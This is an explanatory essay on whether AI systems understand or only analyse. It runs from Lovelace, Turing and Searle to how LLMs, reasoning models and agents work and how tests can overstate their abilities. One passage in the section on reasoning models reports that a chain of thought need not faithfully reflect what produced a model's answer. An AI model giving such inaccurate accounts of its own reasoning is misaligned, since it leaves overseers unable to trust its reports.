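# Can AI systems understand and reason, or only analyse?

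## What does it mean to say that computers only analyse?

Computers carry out procedures on data. People have asked whether a machine could also reason about a problem, or understand what its data are about, almost since the first design for a general-purpose computer. One popular answer is that computers only analyse, and that only people can reason and understand. The question has become more pressing with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which converse in ordinary prose. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training afterwards.

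Writers who say that computers only analyse are making several different claims, which is much of the reason the idea is hard to test. An essayist in The Hedgehog Review (2023) holds that AI "can only analyze, and not intuit", and infers that it can never have common sense. *The Human Edge* (2025), published by EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, describes AI as a tool that analyses patterns and whose outputs "may mimic human thought but lack genuine understanding". London Business School's *Good news for human beings* says that machines "cannot think abstractly or form an opinion".

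### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

The best-known early version of this claim comes from Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician. Charles Babbage had designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. In 1843 Lovelace translated Luigi Menabrea's 1842 account of the engine and added her own *Notes by the Translator*. In the last of these, Note G, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. It "can follow analysis", but it could not anticipate "any analytical relations or truths".

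"Analysis" here means the branch of mathematics that works with functions and series in general symbols. In Note A, Lovelace compared the engine with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could only add, and wrote that the engine was to the earlier machine as analysis is to arithmetic. So she was praising the engine highly when she said it could follow analysis, and the limit she saw was that it could not anticipate it. She also opened Note G with a warning that people tend first to overrate a remarkable new thing and then, in reaction, to undervalue it. She left open whether the engine could follow analysis in its whole extent, which she thought only the engine's existence and experience of its results could settle to everyone's satisfaction. This could not be tested at the time because Babbage completed none of his machines in his lifetime, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the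 creation of the 1843 notes*.

Menabrea had drawn the line more sharply in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. He divided mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws, and a part that needs reasoning. The machine could take over the mechanical part, but it was "not a thinking being", so it had to exclude "all methods of trial and guess-work". For example, the engine can calculate a formula for one value of n after another, but if the formula equals π when n is infinite, the engine cannot recognise this, because that would mean interpreting a result. If somebody has foreseen the case, though, a card can order the engine to put π in. More generally, Menabrea held that interpretation lies beyond the machine unless people can express the interpretation itself in the machine's symbols. The limit therefore depends on what people can write down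 as a rule, which may change. Lovelace loosened the restriction on trial and guesswork in a footnote, where she wrote that the engine could in some circumstances feel about to discover which of several contingencies had occurred and shape its course accordingly.

The British mathematician Alan Turing replied to Lovelace's passage in 1950, but the passage has kept its defenders. A writer in The American Scholar argues that the computer still does only "whatever we know how to order it to do", through elementary operations on bits.

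### Analyse, reason, rationalise, understand

Not everyone uses "analyse" for something computers can do. Erik Larson, an AI critic quoted in Mind Matters (2021), says machines can calculate but not analyse. He describes calculation as "connecting known dots" and analysis as "making a leap or guess that explains them". Philosophers call such a leap abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Larson and the Hedgehog essayist probably agree about what computers cannot do, even though only the essayist would say that computers can analyse.

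Most people who say that computers only analyse mean that computers process given data by fixed or learned procedures without grasping what the data are about. Anyone can observe that a computer processes data by procedures, but whether it grasps what the data are about is the point in dispute. Using "analyse" in this sense treats a lack of understanding as if it had also been observed.

Reasoning is reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps that bear on whether the conclusion is true. A lucky guess or a recited answer does not count. This definition does not restrict reasoning to people, but a machine that prints steps is not necessarily reasoning, because those steps might have no bearing on its answer.

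People sometimes say that computers cannot "rationalise", a word with both a favourable and an unfavourable sense. In the older, favourable sense, to rationalise something is to make sense of it by reason. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) includes "to form a rational conception of" among its definitions, and people sometimes still use the word this way. In the unfavourable sense, which comes from psychology, a person acts first and finds the reasons later. Merriam-Webster's entry *rationalize* defines this as providing "plausible but untrue reasons for conduct". Freud (1929), in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, credited the term to "Rationalization in Everyday Life", a short paper that Jones, a British psychoanalyst, read at a congress in Salzburg in 1908.

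The psychologist Fiery Cushman calls rationalisation "exactly the opposite of rational action" in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). In rational action, a person starts from beliefs and desires and works out what to do. For example, a man believes that an attacker threatens his life, wants to live, and shoots. In rationalisation, the man shoots first and concludes from having done so that the other man was a threat. Psychologists have documented this habit in many experiments, and Cushman still argues that it is useful on the whole. Saying that computers cannot rationalise is therefore close to praise in the psychologist's sense, although in the everyday sense of the word it is a charge of incapacity.

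Philosophers often begin from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. One way to make this more precise, favoured by the philosopher James Woodward, is as the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. For example, someone who understands a bicycle can tell you what would happen if the chain came off. Accounts of understanding differ beyond this starting point.

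### Four things a machine might lack

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues sort the accounts of understanding that philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists use. They find two core accounts, one based on abilities and the other on internal models. People may add requirements about a system's history or its experience to either account. The researchers do not defend any of these views, but they want people who argue about machine understanding to state which one they mean. The same categories can be applied to the claim that computers only analyse.

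On an ability-based account, a system understands a subject if it performs well across the right range of cases, whatever goes on inside it. London Business School's remark that machines cannot think abstractly and Lovelace's remark about anticipating truths are both about ability in this sense. They are claims about what machines will fail to do, so a test can count against them.

A different complaint is that the machine gets its answers in the wrong way. This complaint rests on the model-based account, which holds that understanding depends on internal workings that capture how the parts of the subject depend on one another. EDRM's description of AI as producing language "in a statistics-based manner" suggests this complaint, as does the common charge of pattern matching, which means answering by similarity to examples already met without using the structure of the problem. Good performance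 is only indirect evidence of such workings, so investigators have to look inside the system, using methods that are still unreliable in places.

EDRM also writes that AI consists of "statistical abstractions disconnected from the world". This objection is about whether a system's history connects it to the world. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". On this view, the label is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. For LLMs, the dispute is over whether text provides enough of a connection. Some philosophers argue that it does, because its writers had dealings with the world. Others hold that a system needs senses and a body, or intentions to communicate.

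Finally, a machine might lack experience. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even if she knows what the word means. EDRM makes the same kind of claim when it says that AI "is not experiential". No one has an accepted way to measure experience in a machine, and in humans the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone does understand.

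EDRM makes three of these complaints in a single paragraph, but there is no obvious reason why they should all be true or all be false. A machine with no experience might still solve every problem put to it. The Hedgehog essay starts from the premise that intuition is a "metaphysical" experience and ends by predicting that AI will keep making stupid mistakes. To get from a premise about experience to a prediction about ability, it needs an argument that the ability requires the experience. Without that argument, a machine that stopped making the mistakes would not count against the premise.

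### Two programs and a falling object

Chen and colleagues have a small example that shows how far the accounts can diverge even when everybody agrees on the facts. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One of them, LOOK-UP, holds a finite table of observed distances: so far in one second, so far in two. The other, EQUATION, computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On a certain test LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the questions and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air friction, whereas the distances in the table came from real falls and so include it.

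Two scientists could disagree about which program understands falling objects better. One who thinks understanding consists in scoring well on the test will pick LOOK-UP. Another treats the score only as evidence of understanding and picks EQUATION because, unlike the table, it explicitly represents how distance depends on time.

If a user asks both programs about 2.5 seconds, a time that is not in the table, EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25 and returns about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing. Someone who holds an ability-based account can therefore side with EQUATION too, provided that the relevant abilities include handling new cases. What an ability-based account implies about the example depends on which questions are on the test, because a test that used only times in the table would not show this difference between the programs.

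The model-based account gives a steadier verdict, but it also has a difficulty. If someone's brain somehow encoded Newton's law of gravitation but they always misapplied it, few people would say they understood the law. The right structure also has to help produce the answers, and a defender of the model-based account who grants this makes understanding depend partly on abilities again.

The programs' histories give a mixed result. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, the program is directly tied to objects falling through air on Earth and might understand those particular falls, though it would be generous to say that it understands gravity. The example doesn't give EQUATION's history. Experience doesn't distinguish the programs, since nobody supposes that either has any. Chen and colleagues note a likeness to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about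 a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. People may deny that he understands Chinese partly because his experience would differ so much from a Chinese speaker's.

EQUATION is also a computer program, and a very simple one, so "computers only analyse" can't just mean that all computers are like LOOK-UP. EQUATION follows a fixed procedure, somebody else discovered its formula, and Lovelace would readily have said that people ordered it to do what it does. Whether it "only analyses" depends on which of the four things the speaker thinks is missing.

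### How current systems work

LOOK-UP and EQUATION are easy to judge because anyone can read what is in them. LLMs are not like this, and the reason lies in how developers make them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic process. A neural network is a set of simple units in layers, joined by connections, and each connection has a number attached to it, its weight. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next:

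P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over collections of text that often contain trillions of words. To write something, the model predicts a token, the software appends it, and the model predicts again from the longer text.

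Most LLMs use a design called the transformer. Its central part, attention, updates the model's numerical representation of each token with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

The first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train this model further on examples of prompts with good responses, and then on people's rankings of alternative answers, so that helpful and honest responses become more likely.

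A reasoning model is a language model that has had further training on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model writes out intermediate work, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. If the answer passes the check, the attempt earns a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar text more probable. After many rounds, models tend to write longer working, try alternatives and go back over errors, because text of that sort more often ends in a correct answer. The chain of thought works rather like scratch paper, since every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction. However, it need not be faithful, meaning that it need not report what actually produced the answer. When the reward depends only on the final answer, this training does not directly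 require the chain of thought to be faithful.

This is trial and guess-work on an enormous scale, which Menabrea believed a machine had to do without. It also makes Lovelace's sentence harder to apply. Engineers choose the data, the problems and the rewards, and they write the training procedure, but they do not write the weights, and they cannot reliably predict everything a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Note G does not settle whether an order to learn is also an order to do whatever the learner ends up doing, because the engine Lovelace described did not learn.

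Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the argument that because developers train LLMs to predict tokens, LLMs only predict tokens and therefore cannot reason. This argument ignores later training, which rewards other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The remark about elementary operations on bits calls for similar caution, since it is true of every program, whatever the program can do. Facts about training are still relevant. The data limit what a model can learn, and mathematicians have proved that certain kinds of transformers cannot solve certain problems without extra steps or changes to the design. But such facts leave many questions about ability open, and answering those requires examining the trained model.

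People increasingly examine agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, usually with software tools, to complete a task. The model at the centre of an agent still produces text. Software called the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model then writes a request, such as to search the web or run a program. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The harness determines the model's input, memory and tools, so the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

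So the question "does the AI understand this?" leaves unclear what "the AI" refers to. Chen and colleagues recommend asking whether a particular system understands a particular target. The system might be the trained model alone, the model with its tools, or a model and a person working together. The answer may depend on which is meant, just as graduates of a language school might understand logic with pencil and paper but not without them. In the claim that computers only analyse, "computers" covers all of these systems, as well as EQUATION.

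### What a test result can show

Generalisation is performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data. It is easy when the new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose we improve LOOK-UP so that it draws a straight line between neighbouring entries to estimate the distance for times that fall between them. Let the entries be 19.6 metres at 2 seconds and 44.1 metres at 3 seconds, which the formula gives if we ignore air resistance. For 2.5 seconds, the improved program gives 31.85 metres, about 4% too high. This is interpolation, which means predicting in a region that the known examples cover well. If we extend the same line to 10 seconds, the program gives about 216 metres, while the formula gives 490. This is extrapolation, which means predicting where there are few examples or none, and the large error shows that the program never had the law. When the new cases differ in kind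 from the training cases, researchers call them "out of distribution".

No LLM is literally a look-up table. Millière and Buckner point to evidence that LLMs produce text found nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise, though they do store some passages word for word. The more serious sceptical position is that LLMs resemble the improved LOOK-UP. On this view, they interpolate over a vast stock of human writing, which covers so much that the gaps rarely show, and they become unreliable outside it. It is much less clear what counts as "between" two examples for a legal question or a riddle than for falling objects, because the answer depends on which similarities matter. A training set of trillions of words is also too large for anyone to read.

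A related problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. Giving a model a contaminated test is like asking LOOK-UP only about listed times. A model can also score well by using a shallow pattern, such as a tendency for the right answers to be longer. In both cases, the model's performance on the test exceeds its competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure.

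Examiners of people face this problem too, but they know from long experience what else is usually true of a person with a given score. Chen and colleagues use the example of the bar exam, which law graduates sit for a licence to practise. They cite a result that put GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, in the top tenth. A graduate with a score like that usually has some experience of the law and can handle cases the exam didn't cover. A model with the same score may lack that experience and ability, and an examiner can't tell from the score alone.

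A model can also fail a task despite having the ability being tested. It may fail a long calculation because the test harness cut off its working, or misread a badly worded question that it could otherwise have answered. Millière and Buckner therefore want experiments designed like those in cognitive science, with new material and controlled variations that separate the ability in question from the task's other demands. They would combine these with direct study of the mechanisms inside the model that cause its answers.

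## Is there a reason in principle why a machine could not understand?

Test results can overstate or understate what a machine understands, so some philosophers have looked for an argument that would settle the question without tests. Such an argument would have to show that no machine, or no machine of a certain kind, could understand, however well it was built. Some of these arguments imply that machines will fail at a particular task, so a machine that succeeds at it is evidence against them. According to others, even a machine that did everything a person does would not understand. No test can refute this second kind of argument, but it also implies no limit on what machines will be able to do.

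### Descartes's universal instrument

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes gave two ways to tell a person from a machine built to look like one. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out when somebody touched it in a certain place, but it could not, in the translation that Millière and Buckner quote, "give an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence". Second, a machine might do some things better than any person, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was not acting from knowledge.

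Both tests rest on the same argument. Descartes held that reason is a universal instrument, which people can use in any situation, while a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements to act in all of life's situations as reason lets people act. The phrase then meant impossible for all practical purposes, so even he was not claiming a strict impossibility.

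Descartes's premise that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action suited the clockwork of 1637, but not a general-purpose computer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can carry out any procedure that any machine of its kind can, if it receives a description of the procedure as data. One arrangement of parts can therefore perform indefinitely many actions. A defender of Descartes could say that somebody still has to write a program for each action. That was a fair point for much of the history of computing, but it is much weaker against a language model, which can translate, do sums and draft letters with the same weights.

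Descartes judged understanding by ability, and his argument predicts that anyone who talks to a machine about enough different things will be able to tell that it is a machine. Millière and Buckner report that LLMs now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges typed messages and has to tell a machine from a person. They also report that models which solve advanced mathematical problems can still give wrong answers to variations on "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" A Cartesian could take some comfort from those errors, but they are evidence about the range of particular systems, and the argument that no machine could have a wide enough range has lost its main premise.

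### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

Turing proposed the test in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) and then answered nine objections to the idea that machines might think. Lovelace's objection can be stated as the argument that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do, that thinking involves originating something, and that a machine therefore cannot think.

Turing replied that Lovelace had described the machine she had evidence about, and that her evidence did not rule out a machine that learns. He then took up two stronger versions of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing answered that nobody can be certain their own original work did not come from something a teacher taught them, or from following well-known general principles. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered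 that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out the consequences of what he had told them to do. He thought that people who find such surprise impossible are assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

Turing's reply that machines often surprised him isn't very strong on its own, since dice surprise people too. His remarks about learning have held up better. Near the end of the paper, he suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, and he predicted that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

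Whether a test could count against Lovelace's objection depends on what "originate" means. If it means producing a result that nobody had before, one new result from a machine would refute the objection. If it means that the credit belongs to the machine and not to its engineers, no output could settle the question, because the credit depends on the machine's history.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

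Another objection Turing considered was that nobody could write a set of rules saying what a person should do in every circumstance. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this objection to attack the AI research of his day, in which programmers wrote knowledge as symbols and explicit rules. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million might be enough for a very great intelligence.

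Dreyfus thought there was a more fundamental problem than the number of items. To apply a rule, you have to recognise that you are in a situation it covers. If that recognition takes another rule, you have to recognise when to apply that rule too, and so on without end. People can talk to each other, so for them the regress must stop. Dreyfus took from Wittgenstein the idea that it stops because people are in a situation whose demands make the right interpretation obvious. He argued that a computer is not in a situation, so its regress could stop only at items of data that mean the same thing in every context. He saw no reason to believe that the human world consists of such items, and concluded that a digital computer could not be made to understand ordinary language or cope with ordinary life.

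His example was the sentence "The idea is in the pen", said during a conversation about promising authors. People find it odd but understand it. A program with rules about what fits into a fountain pen, a playpen or a pigpen could only reject the sentence or guess. Its programmer could add a rule afterwards, but the machine would always lag behind people. The argument is about ability, and it predicts a failure that is easy to test for.

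Turing had answered that even if nobody can list rules of conduct, there may still be laws of behaviour, which describe what people do. Dreyfus agreed that the brain obeys physical laws, but replied that AI researchers were trying to process information about the world, not solve the physical equations for a brain. He added that calculating a brain's behaviour in such detail might be beyond any physically possible computer.

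But the same reply can be made for neural networks. An LLM's arithmetic follows strict rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about pens or ideas. Dreyfus himself said that the problem was the need for explicit rules for handling information, not that computers ultimately operate on binary numbers. The arithmetic in a network therefore has much the same role as the chemistry in a brain, and the regress does not arise. He also wrote of computers that "every bit of data always has the same value", but a transformer's attention mechanism gives "pen" different numerical representations in a sentence about authors and a sentence about pigs.

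Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later distinguished two research programmes, one that saw the computer as a system for manipulating mental symbols and another that saw it as a medium for modelling the brain. The regress is a problem for the first. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a critique in the same philosophical tradition, grants that deep learning escapes the trap of explicit rules, and objects instead that a transformer calculates what is relevant without caring about it. A system that cared about nothing could still interpret the sentence about the pen correctly, so no test of interpretation can support or refute this objection.

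Dreyfus also never claimed that an artificial thinker was impossible to build. The preface to his book quotes him as seeing no reason in principle against an artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like a human being's. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) states a strong form of this view, in which a body's physical limits, its metabolic costs and its coupling of sensing with movement are part of what intelligence is. It also notes that some robot-control models, such as OpenVLA and pi-0, now learn from images, language and recorded robot movements together. Engineers can therefore supply some of what this view requires. They have not supplied a metabolism, but anyone who objects on that ground would have to show that understanding depends on one.

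Dreyfus was probably right that people cannot write down most everyday human skills as rules. But developers now train models on examples instead, so his argument about rules does not show that a machine could not learn those skills.

### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and a later book, tried to prove mathematically that the human mind is not a computer. They started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

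1. A computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system, F.
2. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and F includes basic arithmetic, then there is a true statement G that F cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician's mind is not equivalent to F. The same goes for every other such system, so the mind is not a computer.

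Gödel constructed the sentence G so that, through a numerical code, it states that the formal system F does not prove G. If F is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

The difficulty is in step 3. What the mathematician can see is a conditional:

if F is consistent, then G is true.

F can prove this conditional too. To conclude G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. People may have good grounds for believing that a simple system is consistent, but it is hard to see how anybody could check this for a system complicated enough to match everything a mathematician can do.

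Nobody knows that human mathematicians are consistent, either. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published what he took to be secure foundations for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. If human reasoning is inconsistent, Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it, and if it is consistent, people may still be machines that cannot prove their own consistency. Lucas answered that people, unlike an inconsistent formal system, withdraw one of their beliefs when they notice a contradiction. People do this, but a programmer could make a machine do it too.

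Turing had already made the basic reply in 1950, when he pointed out that people had asserted, but not proved, that the human intellect is free of such limits. The limits on machines are real limits on what they can do. The argument makes the most exact prediction of all, since for each consistent machine it specifies a sentence, G, that the machine cannot prove. But it is useless as a test of people against machines, because a person would have to establish G for a machine that matched them in everything else, and to do that they would first have to know that the machine was consistent.

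### The Chinese Room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He identifies the characters only by their shapes and uses the rulebook to look up which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

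Searle used the room to support an argument that he later set out in steps:

1. Programs work on symbols by their form alone (syntax).
2. Minds grasp what symbols are about (semantics).
3. Working on symbols by their form is not enough for grasping what they are about.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* uses the word "knife" to illustrate the contrast. To a computer the word is a pattern of bits, whereas for a person it has many associations that change with the situation. A knife beside jam and bread means something different from a knife in the hand of a jealous lover.

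According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender of the reply can object that this assumes what Searle needs to prove. The man might be carrying out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself, much as no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese.

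Intuitions about this case are hard to interpret, partly because the room is so much smaller than anything that could do the job. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A man doing one of these every second would need more than 6,000 years for each token. This doesn't refute premise 3, but it suggests that picturing a man with a book is a poor way to test it.

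The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot, with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man would not know where they came from. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding, since the reply adds a connection to the world. That seems right, but many people who think machines could understand never held that a program was enough, and they can accept the addition.

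Searle thought that brains are machines and that they think, so some machines think. He denied only that running a program is enough to produce understanding, which is a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. The Open University similarly takes the doubts that Searle and Dreyfus raise to count against "strong" AI, but not against building useful simulations of human intelligence.

The man's answers are perfect by stipulation, so no exam could show that he doesn't understand. He lacks a connection between symbols and things, or perhaps the experience of understanding. Turing had answered a similar objection about consciousness by saying that, by such a strict standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Searle replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how anyone can detect it. Both replies are fair, and together they show that the argument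 has little to do with what a machine will be able to do.

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2024), in *Do artificial intelligence systems understand?*, use the same distinction between syntax and semantics. They hold that a system can solve a problem by a procedure it has inferred from data, without understanding the data or the task. That is plausible, and LOOK-UP, the program that holds a table of falling distances, may be an example. But they also say that understanding signs takes intuition, which they define as an immediate grasp that comes from an "irrational process". By that definition, no procedure could count as understanding, whatever it achieved. They add that one can explain these machines as algorithms without mentioning meaning, but a physiologist could in principle describe everything in a brain without mentioning meaning either.

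### A machine that looks everything up

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block argued that good conversation is not enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place within a certain time, such as an hour, all written down in advance by programmers. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It would pass the Turing test just by searching a list. So whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers. This is an argument for a model-based account of understanding and against a purely ability-based one.

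Nobody could build Block's machine. If a speaker had only ten sensible choices at each word, a table of all 100-word conversations would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block could accept this, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. Under that definition, any machine with that capacity would have to be intelligent, even one that could exist only in the imagination.

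His point about the definition still holds, but the size of the table also supports an argument in favour of machines. A real machine that converses well about almost anything can't be doing it by look-up, so its performance is some evidence of how it works. A table small enough to build would fail once the conversation left the stored cases, and a test could detect that. Only a complete table, which is impossible to build, could pass every test of its chosen length. We still don't know what LLMs do instead of looking answers up, and they may be interpolating between familiar examples.

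### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller presented a thought experiment about language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk, but then the islander describes a coconut catapult and asks it to build one and explain how it works. Later she asks how to fight off an angry bear with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what these words refer to.

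The argument for this is that meaning is a relation between the forms of language and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only the forms, and a learner cannot work out a relation from only one side of it, so a system that learns from text alone cannot learn meaning. Millière and Buckner connect this argument with an older puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, about someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language.

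Millière and Buckner describe several replies. One draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that words refer to things through a chain of use that leads back to those things. Someone who has only overheard a physicist's name can still use it to refer to him. An LLM's words may refer in the same way, because the people who wrote its training text used those words to refer to things. Kripke, though, thought a speaker must intend to use a name the way the person they learned it from used it, and it isn't clear that LLMs have intentions. Some philosophers have since argued that reference can be passed on without this intention. But LLMs also seem able to name new things, such as parts of a picture they have made out of typed characters, and no earlier chain of use connects those names to the things they name.

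Another reply is that a word's meaning comes largely from its role among other words. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" mean something, although you can't point to either. Text contains plenty of evidence about these roles, so a model might learn them from it. Critics doubt that statistical relations between words amount to the inferences that give words their roles.

Bender and Koller restricted their claim to systems that learn from form alone, a restriction that matters more now than in 2020. Later training adds people's judgements of answers and the results of automatic checks, and many models also learn from images. Millière and Buckner cite an argument that training on people's judgements can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, because it favours states that lead to factually accurate answers. Whether this counts as learning meaning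 is still open to dispute, but these models no longer learn from form alone.

Bender has kept to her position. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text, and in her view readers supply the meaning. The original thought experiment was partly a prediction about ability, that the octopus would fail when a new practical problem came up, such as a bear attack. Today's chatbots usually give sensible advice about bears. Anyone who says that chatbots still handle only form must therefore mean that they lack a connection to the world or an intention to communicate, and good advice isn't evidence against that.

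### Inferring an explanation

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Erik Larson argued that understanding ordinary language and events constantly depends on abduction, which means inferring an explanation for what has been observed. He argued that computers perform only deduction, which draws out what must follow from premises, and induction, which generalises from cases, and that no combination of the two yields abduction. He concluded that general intelligence is out of reach until somebody makes a discovery that nobody yet knows how to make, though this does not prove that it is impossible.

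A partial reply comes from statistics. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, distinguish thinking of possible explanations from choosing the best one, and note that programs can do the choosing by using Bayes' theorem:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The probability of a hypothesis, given some evidence, is proportional to how probable the hypothesis was beforehand multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose you find your lawn wet. There was a 30% chance of rain and a 10% chance that somebody had used the sprinkler, and either would wet the lawn nine times out of ten. The products are 0.27 and 0.09, so rain is three times as probable as the sprinkler. A very simple program can do this calculation, but somebody had to think of rain and the sprinkler first, and Larson's challenge is mainly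 about that step.

LLMs appear to suggest explanations. Floridi and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom Alice finds unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. A chatbot suggests that he slipped on the coffee, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and says that slipping is plausible because of the spill. The researchers call this an "abductive appearance". They argue that the model has learned which words tend to follow which from the enormous number of explanations people have written, so it produces text that reads like an explanation without inferring anything or checking the result against the world.

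They predict that models will fail when a puzzle departs from familiar formats or the situation is truly new, and that models will offer an explanation where a careful person would ask for more information. These predictions are useful because a test can detect the failures. When models succeed, the researchers answer that the models may have seen many similar examples in training. That is a reasonable doubt about any particular test, but if they gave the same answer to every success, no result could count against their view. They would need to say beforehand which problems are new enough to test it.

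Floridi and colleagues also accept that as models improve, the models' explanations become harder to tell from people's. If that continues, the claim that LLMs don't perform abduction will be less about what they can do than about how they work internally. The claim is also only about the model alone. Floridi and colleagues say that LLMs don't check their hypotheses unless engineers connect them to other systems, and they take this exception as support for their view. But an agent that runs an experiment and reads the result is an LLM connected to other systems, so their argument doesn't show that agents can't check hypotheses.

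Larson may still be right that nobody has a good theory of how people come up with hypotheses, but he was wrong to see that as a barrier. Developers didn't need such a theory to train systems that propose plausible hypotheses.

### From prediction to reasoning

Floridi and colleagues also stress that a reasoning model writes its intermediate work by completing tokens, as it does everything else. This is true, but it makes it tempting to infer that a system trained to predict text can do nothing else. Millière and Buckner warn against this inference, which they call the redescription fallacy.

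A process that selects for one result can produce abilities that help to achieve it. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave descendants, yet people do much besides reproduce, including algebra. Training a language model to predict the next token could also produce other abilities. Suppose a model has to continue the text "487 multiplied by 263 is". The correct continuation is 128,081, and unless the model has memorised the answer, the most reliable way to predict it is to multiply. This doesn't prove that any particular model multiplies, since it might use a rough shortcut and get some digits wrong, but it does show that a system can predict the next token by working out the answer.

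The fallacious argument is usually a complaint about a machine's inner workings, and nothing definite follows from it until somebody says which tasks prediction can't accomplish. Mathematicians have done this for some tasks. Millière and Buckner describe problems with many steps that must be done in order, which a transformer cannot solve in a single pass through its layers. It can solve a larger class of problems if it writes out intermediate steps. This is a limit in principle, but it applies only to a particular design used in a particular way.

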